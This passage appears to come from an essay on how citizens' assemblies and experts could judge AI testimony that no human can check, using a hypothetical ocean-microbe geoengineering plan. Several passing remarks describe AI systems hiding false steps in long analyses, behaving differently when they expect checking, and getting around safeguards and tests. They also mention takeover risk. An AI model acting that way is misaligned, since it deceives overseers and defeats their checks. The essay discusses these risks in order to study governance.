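| Consequences that someone can describe | French members heard from countries that allow assisted dying | The AI system can describe them, but nobody can check the description |
| Time | Irish members spent five weekends on abortion | Depends on how urgent the decision is |

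These shared conditions may not all be essential. A short list probably matters, since the French climate convention had 149 proposals and never found out whether they met its target. Nobody has tried removing the experts. Studies of the Deliberative Reason Index found no consistent effect of complexity, but those forums dealt with subjects that specialists at least partly understood.

Some questions are too big for one person but not for a group of experts. No single scientist understands every part of a climate model, but someone understands each part and can question the people who built the next part. With the microbes, there would be no such network of experts to consult. That also undermines the idea behind the deliberative poll, which is meant to estimate informed opinion, because nobody could be informed.

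### Judging a witness whose claims nobody can check

Patients usually can't check a doctor's diagnosis, but it can still be reasonable for them to believe it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers the harder case of a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turns similar evidence into tests of a witness's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can apply them.

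A novice can't follow most of an expert's argument but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and insists that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the denier ignored the evidence. If the denier had called two of the fossil animals reptiles, the reply would have been false but looked like a rational answer.

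An AI system trained to write fluent answers will rarely fail this test, so members learn little when it passes. Goldman already distrusted quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. Members would learn more from a second AI system assigned to attack the plan, since they could watch for objections the first left unanswered. This would work only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones before an audience that can't follow the details. Nobody has established that this holds for questions beyond human understanding.

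The system could also break its analysis into steps small enough for biologists to check one at a time. If that worked, the question would no longer be entirely beyond human understanding. But the risk of missing an error grows with the number of steps. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error that the checker misses, the chance of missing none is about 37 per cent (0.999^1,000). A deceptive system could also put a false step where people were least likely to notice it.

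Anderson ranks witnesses by their credentials, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question, and a web search is usually enough to place someone on her scale. But credentials depend on the approval of other experts, and no human knows enough about the microbes to assess the AI system's answers. Even if the system did very well on questions about the oceans that scientists can answer, that would be rather like having a doctorate in a neighbouring field, which Anderson ranks well below research experience in the field itself.

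Outsiders can also see some interests. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Members could ask whether the AI system's developer would profit from the microbes, and ask for another system whose developer would not. It would be much harder to find out whether training had given the system aims its makers did not intend.

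Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001 most people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. An AI system could earn trust in the same way, by predicting what the microbes will do in a sealed tank and then in a small bay. After n correct predictions and no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 300 successes would suggest a rate below 1 per cent.

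That rule assumes the tests resemble the real decision. A bay is much simpler than an ocean, and the worst effects might take a century to appear. A system might also behave differently when it can tell that people will check its answers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments.

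### Five witnesses, or one witness five times

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they did not all get their answer from the same place. Suppose five witnesses each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether the microbes are safe, and members believe the majority. If the witnesses reach their answers independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

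If the five are copies of one AI system that all give the same answer, the chance that the majority is right stays at 70 per cent. Consulting all the copies would make members more confident without making them more likely to be right. If each witness is usually wrong, adding independent witnesses makes a correct majority less likely. Five independent witnesses who each have a 40 per cent chance of being right produce a correct majority only 32 per cent of the time. On questions that no human understands, it would be hard to know whether an AI system was right more than half the time.

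Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second witness is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose members think the microbes are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a system that is right 70 per cent of the time judges them safe. The chance that they are safe rises to 70 per cent. If an independent system with the same record agrees, it rises to 84 per cent. But if the second system agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the odds that the microbes are safe are 7/3 × 0.95/0.80, or about 2.8 to 1, a chance of only 73 per cent.

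Systems from rival companies are probably closer to this last case than to full independence, because developers use similar methods and much of the same text. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to span less of the world's moral diversity. This suggests that models from different companies can lean the same way, though it doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes about the oceans. Members should therefore pay most attention when the systems disagree, which they can notice without knowing any biology.

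Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. Experts had reached one on climate change. In one survey, 97 per cent of the climatologists most active in the field agreed that human activity was a significant cause of warming. Human experts could not reach such a consensus on the microbes. Members could suspend judgment, but that would mean accepting the warming that the plan might have prevented, as with solar geoengineering.

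People also don't always use the evidence they have. Anderson cites research in which Dan Kahan and colleagues presented people with supposed climate experts who had strong academic credentials. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communal values considered the expert trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23 per cent of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When the expert called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Members who can't check what an AI system tells them might likewise trust whichever system suits their politics. Discussion with people who hold other values may help, but this research did not test that.

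### The case for letting citizens decide

Even a perfectly reliable forecast of the microbes' behaviour would not settle how much risk to the food chain is acceptable. In 2012 the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts help to work out the means. To make sure that experts pursue those aims, he relied partly on people whose understanding overlaps. A civil servant may know enough economics to question an economist, for example, and a journalist may know enough about policy to question the civil servant. With the microbes, this check would fail at the first step, because no human could question the AI system's analysis.

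Robert Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) is a classic argument against leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts. Dahl called rule by people with superior knowledge "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. Guardians would need good moral judgment as well as technical skill, and he saw no reason to think that people who understood missiles were better than anyone else at deciding how many lives to risk. This part of the argument also applies to an AI guardian, unless someone can show that its moral judgment is better than ours. But the public could supervise nuclear strategists more easily than it could supervise an AI whose reasoning no human expert understands, because human experts could explain what a bomb does to a city and disagreed with one another in public.

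People who build AI are already making value judgments on everyone else's behalf. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. This was only an ordinary poll, but it suggests that many would reject the trade-off Altman describes.

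### Do diverse groups find better answers?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore makes the bolder claim that a large, diverse group can make better decisions than a small group of more able people. Part of her case rests on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In their model, each person looks for improvements in a fixed way and stops when they find none, and the group then builds on the best solution so far. Suppose a city's best planner can improve every bus timetable except one with a bottleneck at the hospital. A second planner who thinks the same way will get stuck there too, but a weaker planner who once worked at the hospital may see a way round it. Under the theorem's conditions, a group picked at random from a large enough pool almost always beats a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals get stuck in the same places.

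The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes most of what it appears to prove. Its conditions guarantee that whenever a solution falls short of the best one, somebody in the pool can improve it, so a large random group is bound to succeed. The group of top performers is in effect one person copied many times. The model still illustrates why variety can help, but it is weak evidence that citizens outperform real experts, who differ from one another.

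However this dispute ends, the theorem doesn't apply to the question about microbes. It assumes that everyone ranks solutions the same way and recognises a better one when somebody proposes it. People who disagree about values rank solutions differently, and they could not tell which solution was better on a question that no human expert understands.

### Why ends depend on the options

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent political decisions. A defendant could fairly reject a verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against ignorant voters. He is therefore open to giving more knowledgeable people more power. Mini-publics partly meet his objection on ordinary questions, because their members study the evidence before deciding. On the microbes, members would fail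 his test of competence, as would every biologist and minister. His argument might then favour letting the AI system decide, but only if someone could establish that it was competent, and that again raises the problem of how to judge its testimony.

Another weakness of Christiano's division of labour is that people often discover what they want by comparing options. Members of British Columbia's assembly agreed that local representation mattered, but they had to look at particular electoral systems to decide what they meant by it. An assembly might ask the AI system to cool the planet and protect fisheries without saying how much of one goal to give up for the other. Suppose one version of the microbes would remove 80 per cent of the excess carbon dioxide with a 1 per cent chance of ruining the world's fisheries, and another would remove 50 per cent with a 0.1 per cent chance. If the AI system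 chose between them by itself, it would be making a value judgment that belonged to the citizens.

Members could make that choice if those four numbers covered everything that mattered. But the AI system would have written the summary, and deciding what belongs in a summary is partly a value judgment. The system might leave out an effect on deep-sea life that members would have cared about but no human had thought to ask about. Other effects may be so unlike anything in human experience that no short description would let people judge them.

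Members could set limits instead of goals, for example by forbidding anything that people could not later undo. Panels on remote hazards have tended to ask for limits like this, and agreeing on a limit takes less knowledge than weighing two complicated outcomes. But somebody has to establish whether people could remove the microbes from the sea. If only the AI system can work that out, the limit is no more reliable than its answer. A stricter rule would forbid any plan unless humans could confirm for themselves that it was reversible. Citizens could insist on this rule without trusting the system, but it might rule out safe plans that would have done a great deal of good.

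Trout (2013), in *Democracy and scientific expertise*, observes that governments often try to create a feeling of legitimacy among citizens rather than accurate beliefs. An assembly that approved the microbes without understanding the plan, relying on an unchecked summary, might reassure the public without improving the decision.

### Who should set the pace of AI?

Landemore and Tang's proposal is about how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI systems. They note that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, but that companies and governments fear giving rivals an advantage by slowing down first. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter will therefore stay only if they trust the others to stay.

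Modest doubts about each rival can prevent an agreement that every company wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals and each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, that chance is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If each is only 75 per cent likely to, the chance falls to 32 per cent and the company should race.

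The comparison fails if racing while everyone else slows down is worth more than the shared slowdown. If it were worth 12, a company certain of its rivals' restraint would have even more reason to race. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less because it "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A company or government less worried about disaster could disagree, so the game they are playing depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed.

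To build trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom every side believes. They argue that evaluators hired by the companies, using risk limits that the companies wrote, could not reassure a rival government. They propose instead a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. It could add independence, but it would still need technical evaluators to find out what was happening inside a laboratory. Even the developers may not know enough. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning in its stock market filing that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

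The pace of AI development nonetheless suits an assembly better than the microbes do. Human experts understand much about current systems, disagree openly about the danger and can offer a few distinct options, such as continuing, slowing down or pausing at a set level of ability. The question resembles those about nuclear waste, where the consequences were uncertain but specialists could explain why. While there are still human experts to advise it, an assembly could also decide whether to let AI systems make decisions that no human can check.

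Time may be short, however. Kornbluh quotes an OpenAI board member's warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. The citizens' assemblies in Česnulaitytė's survey took an average of 47 weeks. Landemore therefore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through existing chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one. Participants would say what they want AI to do and what it should never do. They can answer these questions from their own experience, but a list of principles would leave many of the conflicts between those principles unsettled.

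Landemore admits that the models compiling the answers are not neutral, are hard to inspect and are controlled by a few companies. She points to a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans. A model using these principles was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. The project shows that developers can put public values to use, but in a case where people could check the model's answers for bias. They could not do the same with an analysis beyond their understanding.

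An assembly could decide in advance which AI risks are acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, then review afterwards whether officials kept to those rules. Working out why a system has just failed is a job for engineers, because it is urgent and may involve details that would help an attacker. But if no human expert understands the problem, the engineers might not find the cause. The assembly could then judge whether officials followed the rules, but not whether their actions had made things better or worse.

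Campaigners also disagree about where to hold assemblies. The Citizens' Track on AI wants to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, while DemocracyNext favours local and regional engagement over a single global assembly. Members of a local assembly can judge how their council uses AI, as they did in Snohomish. But one county can't control the pace of an international race, and the effects of the microbes would cross national borders.

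### Do AI mediators help?

AI can also run the discussion instead of giving evidence. Fishkin describes the difficulty of combining mass participation, equality and real deliberation as a trilemma, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats AI mediators as a possible way round it. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

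Small groups in the UK discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each participant wrote down an opinion. One language model drafted several group statements, and a second predicted how strongly each participant would endorse each one. Participants ranked the statements and criticised the top one, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The machine's statements were better at presenting the majority's position and about as good at including the minority's. Groups that used it became less divided, while groups that discussed the subject without a mediator did not. A repeat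 of the exercise with a group chosen to match the UK population showed the same pattern.

These results measure endorsement and agreement, not understanding. The 56 per cent figure is a modest advantage, since two equally good mediators would each win half the time. The topics were also familiar, and people already had opinions on them. In the microbe case, a model that searches for statements people will endorse might find a false one that everybody liked, and nobody in the group could correct it. Asking participants factual questions before and after would show whether a mediator helps people learn about ordinary topics, but nobody could write the answer key for a topic that no human expert understands.

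Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants in the Habermas Machine can't interact directly. They can criticise a draft, but they can't ask someone who disagrees with them why. On a value question, a mediator that stated each side's disagreement as clearly as possible would be more useful than one that played it down.

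Some newer systems require even less effort from people. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck in online deliberation, because participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the system it describes, an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them, and the user can correct what the agent writes. This could allow people with no time for a weekend assembly to take part. But members of mini-publics learn about a subject by reading and arguing, so an agent that does this for its user may end up defending an opinion the user would have dropped after hearing the other side.

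AI had a smaller role in a Korean project described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. An assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district discussed climate policy while other citizens sent in comments online. AI helped people clarify their comments, sorted the comments to show which views were widely shared, and summarised them for the members. Members who doubt such a summary can check it against the original comments if they have access to them. In the microbe case, the original would be the analysis that no human can follow, so members could not check a summary of it this way.
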